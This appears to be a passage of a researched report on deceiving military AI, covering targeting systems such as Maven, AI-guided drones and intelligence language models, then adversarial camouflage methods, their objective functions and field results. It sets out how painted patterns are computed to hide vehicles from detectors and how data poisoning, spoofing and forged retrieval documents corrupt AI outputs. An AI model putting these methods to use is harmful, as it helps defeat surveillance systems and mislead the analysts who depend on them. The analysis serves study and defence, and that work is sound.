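# Deceiving Military AI: Vehicle Camouflage Against Machine Vision and False Data in Intelligence Systems

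## How military AI turns sensor data into reports, and where it can be deceived

Military deception means giving an opponent a false picture of where forces are, what they consist of or what they intend to do. Traditional methods, such as camouflage nets, dummy tanks and staged radio traffic, work on human eyes and ears. Since about 2017, armed forces have been using AI to process sensor data before it reaches a person. Models now mark vehicles in drone video and satellite images, combine findings from several sensors, translate intercepted speech and summarise documents. An army that wants to hide its trucks from an opponent using these models, or to show it trucks that do not exist, has to deceive the models, the people who read their output, or both.

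The best-documented example is the Maven Smart System, which the data company Palantir builds for the US Department of Defense. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) reports a Pentagon official's count of about 50,000 users in January 2026 and more than 100,000 by September. Another official credited the system with helping US forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days of war with Iran, or about 340 a day. Software examines the data first because there is too much for analysts to review alone. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, cites a 2022 estimate by an executive of the satellite company Maxar that one analyst would need 85 years to go through a single day of the company's images.

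### One truck, from sensor to report

Suppose a drone flies over a truck at the edge of a wood. *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, a RAND study from the early 2020s by Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues, describes a hypothetical system of the kind that would process this sighting. AI models analyse the feed from each of three sensors, a fusion system combines their findings, and a person reviews whatever the system reports as present.

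The sensors respond to different things. A camera records reflected light. Synthetic aperture radar (SAR) builds up an image from a moving platform and works at night and through cloud. Smooth metal surfaces and right angles look bright in SAR images. A radio receiver picks up the truck's transmissions, if it makes any. Ordinary paint changes what the camera records but has almost no effect on the other two.

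The camera's images go to an object detector, a model that draws boxes around objects and gives each box a class (such as "truck") and a confidence score. The software then discards every detection that scores below a set confidence threshold. An attacker therefore only has to lower a truck's score below that threshold, for example from 0.7 to 0.4 when the threshold is 0.5.

A detector of this kind processes each video frame separately. A tracker links boxes that plausibly belong to the same object into a path, so it can follow the truck through frames in which the detector missed it. Zhang and colleagues estimated that even if a pattern on a moving vehicle defeated the detector in 99% of frames, the detector would still find the vehicle once every 3.3 seconds on average (one frame in a hundred, at about thirty frames a second). They judged that enough for a clever algorithm to follow it.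 This average probably makes tracking look easier than it would be, because neighbouring frames look nearly alike and the detections are likely to come in clusters with long gaps between them.

Sensor fusion combines findings from several kinds of sensor into one judgement. The most basic rule is a majority vote: if camera and radar both detect a vehicle and the radio receiver picks up nothing, the system reports a vehicle. Voting fails when one unusual case defeats several sensors at once. On this point, the RAND study cites a civilian accident in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018, when a test car with Uber's automated driving system killed a woman who was walking a bicycle across a road. The car had a camera, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. In the last 5.6 seconds, the system changed its classification of her at least six times. Each time, it discarded the record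 of her movement, so it never had enough history to predict that her path would cross the car's. The study recommends fusion software that keeps a running model of the objects around it and tries to match each new finding to one of them, whatever class the detector assigns. An attacker who can make the detector switch between classifying a truck as "truck" and as "building" would gain much less against this software than against Uber's.

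In the last step, an analyst reviews the fused finding and the image behind it, then reports that a certain type of truck was at a certain place and time. A language model may now write that sentence, or condense several hundred like it into a paragraph. The image and the scores may be gone by then, which makes a false finding harder to spot than it was at the detector.

### What the software does in 2026 and what people decide

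In Maven, computer-vision models draw yellow boxes around possible targets and, according to Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon formalizes Palantir's Maven AI as a core military system*, blue boxes around friendly forces and no-strike zones. Analysts validate the labels. According to CSIS, a user then picks a target, compares the available aircraft or weapons by distance, fuel and time to strike, and orders the strike from the same screen. Language models also search thousands of detections for patterns over time. Formally, a person approves the targets that the software finds and ranks, but it is harder to know how much thought goes into the approval. Rozouvan, in *Palantir streamlining software and personnel role towards automated targeting*, understood from the company's representatives that parts of the software can run automatically from sensor to weapon once a person has approved the target.

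On small drones, the model runs on an onboard chip, while a person elsewhere decides whether to attack. The Ukrainian firm TAF Industries fits its Kolibri 10 attack drone with a module that draws rectangles around possible targets and tells classes of vehicle apart. According to the maker, as reported in UA.News' *Ukrainian Kolibri FPV drones have been equipped with an artificial intelligence module*, the drone steers itself to the target after the pilot confirms the attack, even if jamming cuts the link.

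Accounts differ on who selects targets for the Hornet, another drone in Ukrainian service. El HuffPost's *Ucrania combate con drones que siguen solos hasta el objetivo* lists it among drones whose operator chooses and marks the target, which software then tracks for the last seconds of flight. Teslova (2026), in *Ukraine using AI-powered drones to strike Russian targets deep behind front lines*, cites a weapons expert who says Ukraine launches Hornets towards an area over 100 miles away and AI directs them onto targets as they find them. The difference matters a lot to anyone building a dummy truck, which has to fool a person as well as the model if an operator marks the target, but only the model if the drone searches on its own.

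Intelligence agencies also use AI to process text. The CIA's OSIRIS platform uses language models to summarise open sources and answer analysts' questions, and The Cipher Brief's *AI Is Speeding Up Intelligence, But Not the System Around It* adds that some AI-generated products already reach senior policymakers with minimal human involvement. Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026) reports that the agency's deputy director, Michael Ellis, disclosed the first such report in April 2026. According to The Decoder's *CIA plans to integrate AI assistants into all analysis platforms*, Ellis expects these assistants to draft assessments, verify findings and identify trends, but stressed that people would still make the important decisions.

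### Training and use

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a catalogue of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, distinguishes a model's training from its deployment. Most of the confusion about deceiving AI comes from failing to separate these two stages.

In training, people collect images and label them (for example, "this box contains a truck"), and an algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters, to reduce its errors on those examples. If f is the model, θ its parameters, x an image and y the correct label, training searches for the θ that minimises the average loss L(f(x; θ), y) over all the labelled pairs, where L measures how far the model's answer is from the label. In use, the model computes f(x; θ) for each new image x, and θ stays fixed. A Ukrainian military analyst in UNN's *Without GPS and constant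 communication* describes onboard AI as comparing camera images with examples loaded beforehand. That description captures the effect, but a detector of this type stores only the parameters it learned from the examples.

Labelling takes a great deal of manual work. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which took over Maven's image analysis in 2023, counts its labels in the millions, and NGA's *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence* also lists more feedback from analysts to models among its aims. Ukrainian developers quickly retrain small onboard models as the battlefield changes, according to CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*. Images collected in use can therefore become training data, which is the only link between the two stages.

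### Three ways in

Evasion means causing a trained model to err by changing its input x while leaving its parameters θ unchanged. With camouflage, a working camera records a real truck, but the truck's altered appearance leads the model to a wrong output. Camouflage patterns, including those painted on trucks in Ukraine, are therefore evasion rather than poisoning, though popular accounts often confuse the two. The model stays the same however many times a patterned truck passes the camera. If developers later use those images for retraining, the effect depends on the labels. Images labelled "truck" teach the model to recognise the pattern. The images do harm only if labellers mislabel or overlook the truck.

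An attacker can feed false input to a working system in two ways. Spoofing sends a sensor or receiver a false signal that passes for a real one, and data injection places false records, images or text among the system's inputs. The model may make no mistake in either case, because it correctly processes input that corresponds to nothing in the world. Zhang and colleagues point out that a transmitter able to write false echoes into a SAR image could fool the human analyst as well as the AI, because the attack exploits how radar works. Language models can be deceived similarly when they use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which the model searches for documents and answers from them. The contents of a forged document in the archive can then end up in the answer.

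Data poisoning corrupts the data from which a model learns, so that training produces a bad θ. The attacker needs enough control over the training set to insert or modify examples, but may never have access to the deployed system. (Backdoors, which are hidden behaviours triggered by a particular input feature, require the attacker to interfere in both training and deployment.) *Data Poisoning Primer* (Hershkovitz, 2026), a memorandum for Israel's Institute for National Security Studies, uses the term more broadly to include tampering with the sources from which a finished model retrieves. The narrower sense in Vassilev and colleagues is more useful for a defender because the repairs differ. A forged document can be kept out of later answers by deleting it from the archive, but deleting a bad image after training leaves θ unchanged.

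### Counting a detector's errors

Suppose 100 trucks stand in an area, and a detector finds 90 of them and raises 30 false alarms. Its miss rate, the share of real objects that it fails to report, is 10 in 100, or 10%. Its precision, the share of its reports that are correct, is 90 in 120, or 75%. Both figures belong to one setting of the confidence threshold and move when the threshold moves, as in these invented numbers for the same detector:

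| Confidence threshold | Trucks found (of 100) | False alarms | Miss rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 70 | 5 | 30% | 93% |
| Middle | 90 | 30 | 10% | 75% |
| Low | 97 | 150 | 3% | 39% |

Average precision (AP) sums up this trade-off in one number. Evaluators lower the threshold from high to low, plot precision against the share of trucks found, and take the area under the curve on a scale from 0 to 100. The mean AP over all object classes is called mAP. A detection counts as correct only if the box fits the object well enough and the class is right. In the RAND team's own trials, one detector often put a box around a Jeep and labeled it a building. AP scoring treats that as both a missed vehicle and a false building, although an analyst at the screen would still see a box around the Jeep. A fall in AP after an attack therefore doesn't show how many vehicles went undetected.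 Measuring that requires the miss rate at a stated threshold.

Precision also depends on how rare vehicles are in the area searched. If the same detector searches ten times as much similar ground containing the same 100 trucks, it will raise about 300 false alarms instead of 30, and its precision will drop from 75% to 23%. Precision measured on test sets full of vehicles is therefore higher than it would be in a real search, which covers mostly empty land.

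### Hiding and decoying

Hiding is meant to keep a real truck from being reported (a false negative), while decoying is meant to produce a report of a truck that doesn't exist (a false positive). The two errors harm the defender in different ways.

In the chain that Zhang and colleagues describe, people review only the positive detections, because there are too few reviewers to check everything else. If a truck is hidden well enough to score below the detection threshold, no reviewer sees it, and the defender does not learn that the system missed it.

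A decoy that the AI reports as a target takes up an analyst's time, may use up a weapon, and eventually erodes trust in the system. The RAND study expects a flood of false positives to tie up the defender's staff until they are forced to ignore the AI. Tom's Hardware reports that an NGA director put Maven's capacity at 1,000 targeting recommendations an hour, and that in US Army exercises a targeting cell of roughly 20 people matched one of more than 2,000 from the Iraq war. If 20 people had to check 1,000 recommendations an hour, each would have 72 seconds per item. The two figures come from different settings, so this is only a rough indication, but it suggests that staff would have little time to spare for decoys. Decoys also help real trucks hide, because a defender tired of false alarms raises the detection threshold. In the table above, raising it from middle to high triples the number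 of trucks missed.

The worst result of a false positive is a strike on the wrong people. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, recounts the 2019 US raid in Syria on the leader of Islamic State. Maven's software detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack that killed two men and took off a third man's arm. The survivor says they were farm labourers driving home; the US military rejected the claim. The account involves no deception, and the software correctly detected a vehicle. The dispute is about who was in it, which a detector's score does not measure.

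### What the attacker knows about the model

In a white-box attack, the attacker has full knowledge of the target model, including its parameters. A black-box attacker has no such knowledge, though some definitions, including that of Vassilev and colleagues, let the attacker submit inputs and observe the outputs. An attacker without access trains a substitute model, develops an attack against it, and hopes the attack also works on the target. Success against a model other than the one the attack was built on is called transfer.

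Zhang and colleagues tested how much an attacker's knowledge of a classifier matters, using CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs. Their classifier labelled 73% of the clean images correctly. A white-box attack reduced that to 8%. Accuracy fell to 10% when the attacker knew the training data and the model's design but not its parameters, to 15% when the attacker knew only the design, and to 16% with only the data. A black-box attacker, who knew neither, still reduced it to 18%, only ten points above the white-box result. But the attack altered the pixels of a digital file, which cannot be done with paint, and the network was simple. The team also warned that results would vary from case to case. The experiment is good evidence that attacks can transfer between models, but it gives little indication of how often one would work on a truck.

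Most real opponents fall between these extremes. A model on a classified network is close to a black box, but a drone that comes down intact behind enemy lines carries its model with it, and anyone who can read the parameters off the chip has a white box until the next update. Opponents may also be able to obtain some of the training data. The Decoder's *Ukraine captures a Russian position using only drones and ground robots* reports that the software of ZIR, a Ukrainian target-recognition module, was trained on publicly available data, so a Russian laboratory could collect much the same pictures.

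## How a surface pattern makes a detector miss a vehicle

A painted pattern does not change a vehicle's shape or size, but it can lower a detector's confidence score below the threshold. This can happen for two separate reasons.

A surface pattern can make a detector miss a vehicle because the pattern is unfamiliar. If a detector learned from pictures of green, white and sand-coloured trucks, a truck in bright stripes is out of distribution (unlike the examples in the training data), and its score may drop for that reason alone. Painting the stripes requires no knowledge of the model. An adversarial pattern takes more work, because someone has to use a model to compute which colours at each point on the surface lower the score. A computed pattern is usually unfamiliar too, which accounts for part of its effect, so a fair test has to compare it with a pattern that wasn't computed.

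In *ACTIVE* (2023), partly funded by South Korea's Agency for Defense Development, Suryanto, Kim and colleagues ran such a comparison in a driving simulator. They gave four detectors rendered images of cars with different surfaces, but had computed the adversarial pattern against only one, YOLOv3, an older member of the widely used YOLO family. The figures are AP50, the average precision when a box counts as correct if it shares with the true box at least half of the area the two cover together.

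| Surface of the simulated car | YOLOv3 | SSD | Faster R-CNN | Mask R-CNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 90.7 | 92.2 | 87.8 | 94.3 |
| Random pattern | 70.0 | 79.0 | 74.4 | 69.1 |
| Simple camouflage | 60.3 | 59.5 | 58.7 | 67.2 |
| Pattern computed against YOLOv3 | 19.5 | 33.6 | 41.7 | 45.1 |

Simple camouflage lowered YOLOv3's score by 30 points and the computed pattern lowered it by 71, so anyone with paint could get a good part of the effect. Looking unusual had less effect on a newer model, YOLOv7. In a second test with other cars and scenes, a random pattern lowered its score only from 92.5 to 85.7, while the computed pattern lowered it to 41.6.

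In overhead images, random patterns also worked far less well than computed ones. *Texture- and Shape-Based Adversarial Attacks for Overhead Image Vehicle Detection* (Yeghiazaryan, Namburu and colleagues, 2024), a project of Carnegie Mellon University and the US Army Research Laboratory, measured the net share of simulated vehicles that went from detected to missed when a pattern was added. For a random pattern in a few colours, this share was 3% in the simple renderer that the team used for its computations and 20% in a more realistic one. For a pattern computed without practical limits, it was 96% and 70%.

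An unfamiliar pattern loses its advantage once the opponent trains its detector on pictures of it. A pattern computed to fool a detector works only to the extent that the attacker's model resembles the opponent's.

### Why paint matters to a detector

Most of these detectors are convolutional networks. Their early layers apply small filters that respond to patterns in a few neighbouring pixels, such as an edge, a change of colour or a bit of grille. Later layers combine these responses into larger parts, such as wheels and windows, and eventually into a score for "truck". Training only reduces errors on labelled pictures, so if tyres, windscreens and smooth panels of even colour are enough to tell trucks from their surroundings, the network need not learn the outline as well. A surface pattern can then disrupt many of the local cues that produce the score without changing the outline, and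 it can add cues that belong to other objects.

Zhang and colleagues also describe convolutional networks as relying on local structure. In their small classifier experiment, accuracy fell by 20 percent when they shuffled the images' pixels, which destroys that structure.

Shape affects detection too. Yeghiazaryan and colleagues also deformed the vehicles' bodies under ordinary paint, which hid 90% of them in the simple renderer and 79% in the realistic one. A detector that looked only at texture would have found these vehicles. The team judged such large deformations impractical to build or drive.

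### The quantity an attacker minimises

Nearly all published methods for computing a pattern solve some version of one problem. Let T be the texture, that is, the colour at every point of the vehicle's surface. Let v be one viewing condition: a camera angle, a distance, a state of light and weather. R(T, v) is the image that results, and s is the score that the detector gives the vehicle in that image. The attacker looks for the T that minimises

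E_v[ s(R(T, v)) ] + a · P(T) + b · N(T)

where E_v is the average over viewing conditions, P is a penalty for colours that nobody can print, N is a penalty for noisy texture, and the weights a and b set how much the penalties count.

A detector proposes many overlapping boxes, and it detects the truck if even one of them scores above the threshold. Suryanto and colleagues therefore define s as the highest score among all boxes that fit the vehicle closely, whatever class the detector assigns, and lower it. Most earlier methods lowered only the score for the correct class, so a detector could still draw a box around the car under another label.

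The software draws viewing conditions at random, computes the score for each, and adjusts the texture to lower the average. Researchers call this average expectation over transformation. Without it, the computation finds a pattern that works in one photograph and fails when the camera moves. Zhang and colleagues cite an early demonstration from 2018, a 3D-printed turtle whose surface caused an image classifier to label it a rifle. *VFACamou* (Yan, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which computes clothing patterns to hide people from drones, shows how much varying the conditions can help. The detector missed simulated people 93% of the time when the pattern was trained with people at different sizes in the image, and 59% of the time without that variation.

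The printability penalty P measures, for each point of the texture, the distance to the nearest colour on a list of printable ones, and adds these distances up:

P(T) = Σ_i min_c |T_i − c|

Here T_i is the colour at point i and c runs through the list. Without the penalty, the computation tends towards saturated colours, as Yeghiazaryan and colleagues observed. If a printer replaces them with duller ones, the camera records a different pattern from the one that was optimised. Suryanto and colleagues kept the formula but filled the list with the dominant colours of the background, so that the penalty makes a vehicle blend in.

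The noise penalty N, often called total variation, adds up the differences between neighbouring points. It is high for a pattern like television static and low for one made of broad patches. Fine speckle is hard to reproduce on a curved door, and from a distance it blurs into a flat colour because each camera pixel records the average of several points.

Both penalties restrict the choice of pattern, so they usually weaken the attack somewhat. In one of Suryanto and colleagues' comparisons, the detector's AP rose from 22.5 with no penalties to 28.2 with both. The noise penalty alone did not weaken the attack (AP was 20.2), perhaps because patterns with broad patches stay effective across a wider range of distances.

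### Why the computation needs a 3D model and a special renderer

A point on a truck's door appears in different places in images taken from the side and from above, and not at all in an image taken from the far side. To predict how a texture will look under each condition v, the attacker needs a 3D model of the vehicle that records where each point of the texture sits.

The other requirement comes from the way the search proceeds. A texture has many thousands of colour values, far too many for trial and error. The software instead computes a gradient, which states for every value whether raising it slightly would raise or lower the score. By the chain rule, with x for the image,

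∂s/∂T = ∂s/∂x · ∂x/∂T

A detector with known parameters provides the first factor, the effect of each pixel on the score. The second factor, the effect of each point of paint on each pixel, has to come from the renderer. Ordinary game engines produce realistic images but don't calculate the derivatives that measure this effect. A differentiable renderer calculates them along with the image, though usually with cruder light and shadow.

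Dimitriu, Michaletzky and Remeli (2024), in *TACO*, combined the two. A simple differentiable renderer puts the texture on a truck, and a neural network trained on images from the game engine Unreal Engine 5 then adds realistic light and shadow. Because the neural network is also differentiable, the gradient passes through both steps. The network also receives a picture of the same truck painted plain grey, which shows where the shadows fall. The resulting pattern reduced YOLOv8's AP to about 1 on simulated images that were not used to compute it.

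### From patches to whole-vehicle patterns

In 2017, researchers introduced adversarial patches, which are flat printed stickers or boards with a computed pattern. A patch can be designed without a 3D model, but it is visible only from some angles and covers little of a vehicle.

CAMOU (2019) covered the whole vehicle. Its simulator was not differentiable, so CAMOU trained a second network to imitate rendering and detection together and took gradients from that network. The approximation was rough. In a later comparison by Suryanto and colleagues, YOLOv3 had an AP of 59.2 against a CAMOU pattern, which was only slightly better for the attacker than the 60.3 against simple camouflage.

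FCA (2022) used a differentiable renderer, which gave it true gradients for a fully covered car but left out reflections and shadows. When Suryanto and colleagues moved the FCA pattern from that renderer to a game engine, YOLOv3's AP went from 52 back up to 92, because light reflecting off the metal hid most of the texture. DTA, also from 2022, trained a network to reproduce the engine's light and shadow, but its projection distorted the pattern on curved panels, and AP rose from 17 to 42 in the same transfer. ACTIVE, the method of Suryanto and colleagues, projects the texture from three directions and computes it on several car models at once so that one pattern fits many vehicles. With ACTIVE, AP rose from 1 to 7 in the transfer.

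All of these figures come from simulation, and the sequence gives good reason to distrust such figures. A pattern can be nearly perfect in one renderer and useless in another that is only somewhat more realistic, and the difference between simulation and the field is larger than the difference between those renderers.

### Relightable reconstructions

*R-PGA* (Lou, Liang and colleagues, 2026) is the most elaborate answer so far to the problem of realism. It replaces the designer's 3D model with 3D Gaussian splatting, which represents an object as a cloud of soft, partly transparent ellipsoids. Software adjusts the ellipsoids until images of the cloud match photographs taken from many sides. The result looks realistic, renders quickly and is differentiable.

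The technique ordinarily stores a colour for each ellipsoid that varies with the viewing direction, so the colour combines the effects of the paint and the light falling on it. The optimiser can then make one spot on a door dark from the left and bright from the right, which no paint can do. Lou and colleagues store the surface's own colour separately from its roughness, metallic sheen and orientation, and from the surrounding light. The optimiser changes only the surface colour, while the software varies the light. Another model adjusts the background so that a car in evening light doesn't appear against a landscape lit at noon.

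Their second change is to the average in the objective. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a detector's threshold is 0.5. Pattern A gets scores of 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.9 from four directions, and pattern B gets 0.4 from all four. The average favours A (0.3 against 0.4), although the detector finds A from one direction and never finds B. Lou and colleagues saw this in older methods, whose patterns all tended to fail at the same camera angles. Their software keeps a running record of how hard each viewing condition has been and draws the hard ones more often. This approximates minimising a "soft maximum",

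τ · log Σ_i exp(L_i / τ)

where L_i is the detection score under condition i and τ controls how strongly the highest scores dominate the sum.

In simulation, the pattern lowered the AP of YOLOv3, the model it was computed against, from 52.5 to 2.3. YOLOv3 already did badly on plain cars because the test included darkness, fog and views from straight overhead. Of five other detectors not used to compute the pattern, four dropped to an AP between 2 and 6, and the fifth, PVT, dropped from 73.1 to 25.2. Two larger general-purpose models kept much higher scores, with DINO falling from 89.9 to 74.2 and GLIP from 93.9 to 67.5.

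The only physical test used stickers on a 1:24 scale toy Audi. The new pattern cut YOLOv3's AP from 91.3 to 28.4, averaged over three levels of light. Some rival patterns were much more sensitive to light. With one called GCAC, AP was 23 in normal light and 82 in dim light, compared with 18 and 36 for the new pattern. But the older ACTIVE pattern averaged 32.8 on the same toy car, so three years of better simulation had lowered AP by only about four more points.

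### Editing photographs instead of painting models

Fang, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing*, also from Carnegie Mellon and the Army Research Laboratory, use an image generator to repaint the vehicle in a real photograph, without a 3D model. A control network makes the generator keep the vehicle's original pattern of light and dark, which preserves its structure. The team first trains the system to copy a style, either from the vehicle's immediate surroundings or from something typical of the scene, such as trees for cars in a car park. They then train it further to make a known detector classify the vehicle as background.

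The paper's headline figure, a decrease in AP50 of more than 38%, is the smallest margin, in points, by which its method beat two rival styling methods. Compared with unedited photographs, the method lowered AP by at least 69 points, from between 86 and 98 to between 11 and 28, depending on the detector and the images. For detectors not used in training, AP fell by at least 47 points. When multimodal language models were asked whether a vehicle was present in aerial pictures, their accuracy fell from 96% to about 11%.

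These results are for photographs that were each edited differently, so no single paint scheme could match all the edits. The method also doesn't model 3D geometry, so an edit that works from one angle may not work from another. The team projected edited images onto small 3D-printed models and photographed them again. Detection confidence dropped clearly, but the projector was lined up with the camera, so the test didn't show whether the effect holds from other viewpoints. The method looks more useful for finding which appearances a detector handles badly than for designing paint.

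### Fixed colours and splinter patterns

A penalty discourages unprintable colours without ruling them out. *Structured Adversarial Camouflage via Voronoi Diagrams* (2026), from Germany's Fraunhofer IOSB, takes a stricter approach and fixes a small palette in advance. The software scatters seed points over a surface, assigns each a colour from the palette, and gives every other point the colour of its nearest seed. The optimiser can only move the seeds. The result is a mosaic of angular cells, similar to the splinter camouflage armies already use.

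"Nearest seed" is an abrupt switch, which gives no useful gradient. The software therefore blends the colours, giving seed i the weight

w_i = exp(−d_i / τ) / Σ_k exp(−d_k / τ)

where d_i is the distance to seed i. When τ is small, almost all the weight goes to the nearest seed. Because the colours are printable from the start and the cells are broad, the method needs neither penalty.

The tests were entirely digital and covered people's clothing rather than vehicles. They compared each optimised pattern with a random one in the same colours, which isolates the effect of computation. With the palette that worked best, the detector's AP (a stricter version of the measure than AP50) was 70 for a random pattern and 26 for the optimised one. Across models from four generations of YOLO, the average drop was about 37 points. When the team kept the optimised cells but changed the palette, most of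 the effect disappeared. If the same holds for vehicles, a unit could not recolour a woodland pattern for the desert and expect it to keep working, and fading or mud might weaken it too.

Yeghiazaryan and colleagues tested similar restrictions on vehicles, and their results make it hard to say how much practical limits weaken the attack. In the simple renderer, the attack hid 96% of vehicles without limits, 95% with coarse blocks of colour, and 76% with the windows left bare. Combining coarse blocks, bare windows and a fixed palette reduced this to 13%. In the realistic renderer, the same combination hid 45%, no worse than bare windows alone. The fixed palette therefore seems to ruin the attack in the simple renderer but do no further harm in the realistic one.

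### Patterns that also look natural to people

A truck covered in brightly coloured blotches may escape a detector but be obvious to any soldier. Several recent methods therefore also optimise the pattern to be less noticeable to people. Yan and colleagues penalise distance from standard military colours, such as jungle green and desert yellow, and keep local contrast at the moderate level typical of military patterns.

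Xie, Ruan and colleagues (2026), in *Unnoticed Yet Effective*, tried to measure naturalness. Twenty volunteers rated images of camouflaged vehicles, and the team developed instructions that led the language model GPT-4o to give similar ratings. GPT-4o provides no gradients, so they had it score 5,000 images, trained a small network to predict the scores, and added that network to the objective. For the attack, they reduced a general vision model's attention to the vehicle, hoping this would carry over to many detectors.

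In the team's simulations, making the pattern look more natural also made it less effective against detectors. On plain vehicles, YOLOv8 had an average precision (AP) of 55.6, and Grounding DINO, a newer detector that finds objects from text descriptions, had 60.6. A pattern optimized with no terms for human perception cut these to 12.4 and 4.0, but GPT-4o rated its naturalness at 3.8 out of 10. The compromise that the team chose scored 5.9 for naturalness, with APs of 21.8 and 12.0.

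When Xie and colleagues printed the pattern and stuck it on a toy truck, it failed against YOLOv8, whose AP was higher than for the uncovered toy. The paper still ranks the pattern first in this test, on a combined score that gives half the weight to human perception. The three methods with figures from both simulation and scale models compare as follows:

| Pattern and detector | Simulated AP, plain to patterned | Scale-model AP, plain to patterned |
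|---|---|---|
| Suryanto and colleagues, YOLOv3 | 90.7 to 19.5 | 90.8 to 8.8 |
| Lou and colleagues, YOLOv3 | 52.5 to 2.3 | 91.3 to 28.4 |
| Xie and colleagues, YOLOv8 | 55.6 to 21.8 | 73.9 to 83.8 |
| Xie and colleagues, Grounding DINO | 60.6 to 12.0 | 92.2 to 80.2 |

The attacks in the first two rows target the same model used to compute the patterns, which probably explains much of their success. On the same scale model, Suryanto and colleagues' pattern left the newer YOLOv7 with an AP of 48.8.

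Looking natural is also a weaker requirement than being hard to find. Xie and colleagues cite cars decorated with cartoon characters, which people notice at once and accept as art. Their volunteers judged how natural a vehicle looked, and those of Fang and colleagues chose the picture that best matched a reference style. Neither task measures how long an observer takes to spot a vehicle, which an army would want to know.

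### Transfer to an unknown detector

In the small classifier experiment by Zhang and colleagues, an attacker with no knowledge of the target did almost as much damage as one with full knowledge (a loss of 55 points of accuracy against 65). The attack was one of the simplest there is, the fast gradient sign method, which shifts every pixel by a small fixed amount ε in whichever direction increases the classifier's loss L:

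x′ = x + ε · sign(∂L/∂x)

The attack transfers between networks because those trained for the same task on similar pictures depend on similar cues, so a change that hurts one often hurts the other. When the team also blurred the attacker's training pictures to imitate an opponent with a different camera, the attack became only slightly weaker, leaving accuracy at 20% instead of 18%.

This result probably would not carry over to a fielded detector, for several reasons. The classifier gives each tiny picture one of ten labels, so the attack succeeds if it produces any of the nine wrong ones. To hide a truck from a detector, a pattern has to suppress every box that fits the truck, frame after frame. The attack also altered the background, whereas paint changes only the vehicle and has to work despite weather, distance and the effects of a lens. Finally, the classifier was wrong on 27% of clean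 pictures, so it was probably close to error on many of the others.

Results on actual detectors vary much more. Yan and colleagues computed a clothing pattern against Faster R-CNN. That model missed 93% of simulated people wearing it, and its close relative Mask R-CNN missed 96%, but YOLOv9 missed only 56% and YOLOv3 40%. When they computed a pattern against YOLOv8 instead, that model missed 67% and YOLOv9 missed 14%. In the Fraunhofer tests, the average loss ranged from 18 points for the least affected model to 51 for the most affected. The least affected model and one of the most affected were both versions of YOLOv9.

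Even these figures may overstate the attacker's success. The six standard detectors in Lou and colleagues' main test were all trained on COCO, a public collection of everyday photographs, and so were the Fraunhofer models. The papers call such tests black-box because the attacker does not use the target's parameters, but by Zhang and colleagues' definitions, an attacker who has the target's training data has partial knowledge. A detector trained on classified drone footage of military vehicles would differ more from any substitute model than these models differ from each other, and nobody outside the organisations that own such detectors can measure how much more.

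Full knowledge of the model doesn't guarantee that a pattern will work either. Zhang and colleagues had complete access to the models when they moved from the classifier to detectors and a real Jeep. Their patches cut detection to almost nothing in digital tests, but when filmed from a drone, the same patches stopped working above about 100 feet.

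## What vehicle patterns achieve in field tests and in war

The Jeep trial is one of the few published tests of an adversarial pattern on a full-sized vehicle outdoors. Zhang and colleagues concluded from it that patterns meant to hide objects pose less risk to the US military than academic research implies. Since then, a Chinese team has wrapped a whole car in a computer-generated pattern, and Russian crews have painted stripes on trucks, apparently without using a computer to design them.

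### The Jeep in the desert

*Empirical Evaluation of Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Overhead Object Detection Models* (Hartnett, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes the trial in more detail than the RAND report does. The team drove a Jeep Wrangler around a desert property in California while a photographer filmed it from a drone, mostly from 400 feet. They fixed a printed patch four feet square to the roof and laid other patches on the ground along the route. Their main detectors were three versions of a standard model, Faster R-CNN, one further trained on satellite images, one on aerial photographs of cars and one on drone photographs of a Humvee in the desert.

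Before testing outdoors, they digitally pasted patches into each detector's test images. The table gives the results for the larger patch on a scale from 0 to 100. Recall is the share of real objects that a detector finds, averaged here over looser and stricter rules for how closely its box must fit the object.

| Detector trained further on | mAP, no patch | mAP, random patch | mAP, computed patch | Recall, no patch | Recall, computed patch |
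|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite images | 5 | 3 | 2 | 12 | 3 |
| Aerial photographs of cars | 45 | 27 | 0 | 62 | 1 |
| Drone photographs of a Humvee | 71 | 71 | 2 | 77 | 73 |

The Humvee detector's mAP collapsed, but its recall barely changed. It still found the Humvee but also drew false boxes that ranked above the true one, so the patch worked as a decoy for this detector and hid almost nothing. Zhang and colleagues' claim that digital patches reduced detection rates to nearly zero is based on mAP.

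The two accounts differ on the outdoor results. Hartnett and colleagues found no frame in which a printed patch worked as intended, either by attracting false boxes or by making the detector miss the Jeep. The RAND report includes frames from about 100 feet in which the detectors split the Jeep into two objects, and it describes this as an effect that disappeared at greater heights. Both accounts can be true if only the RAND report counts a split box as an effect. Neither account contains evidence that the patches hid the Jeep at any height.

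When the team photographed the printed patches up close with a phone, the detector drew false boxes on them, and patches pasted digitally into the desert footage also worked, so printing alone didn't cause the failure. Hartnett and colleagues suspect the problem was scale. Each pixel of their satellite images covers 30 centimetres of ground, so a patch 160 pixels wide represented a square 48 metres across. They printed it 1.2 metres across, about a fortieth of that width. In a digital test, shrinking a patch to 89.5% of its size removed its effect.

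This makes the trial weaker evidence against patterns than its conclusion suggests. The team used the usual averaging over viewing conditions for only one patch, and varied that patch's size only between half and double, a small range compared with a factor of 40. They acknowledge most of these limits, and suspect that even with much more effort it would be hard to produce a patch that works across a wide range of real conditions.

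### Does distance defeat a pattern?

The RAND report applies the argument about scale to real surveillance. It compares the trial with a camera at 25,000 feet, about 250 kilometres from its target, and concludes that an opponent would need patches at least the size of football fields. On this reasoning, no moving vehicle could carry a useful pattern.

Attack drones come much closer. The width w of an object in an image, in pixels, is roughly

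w = f · W / d

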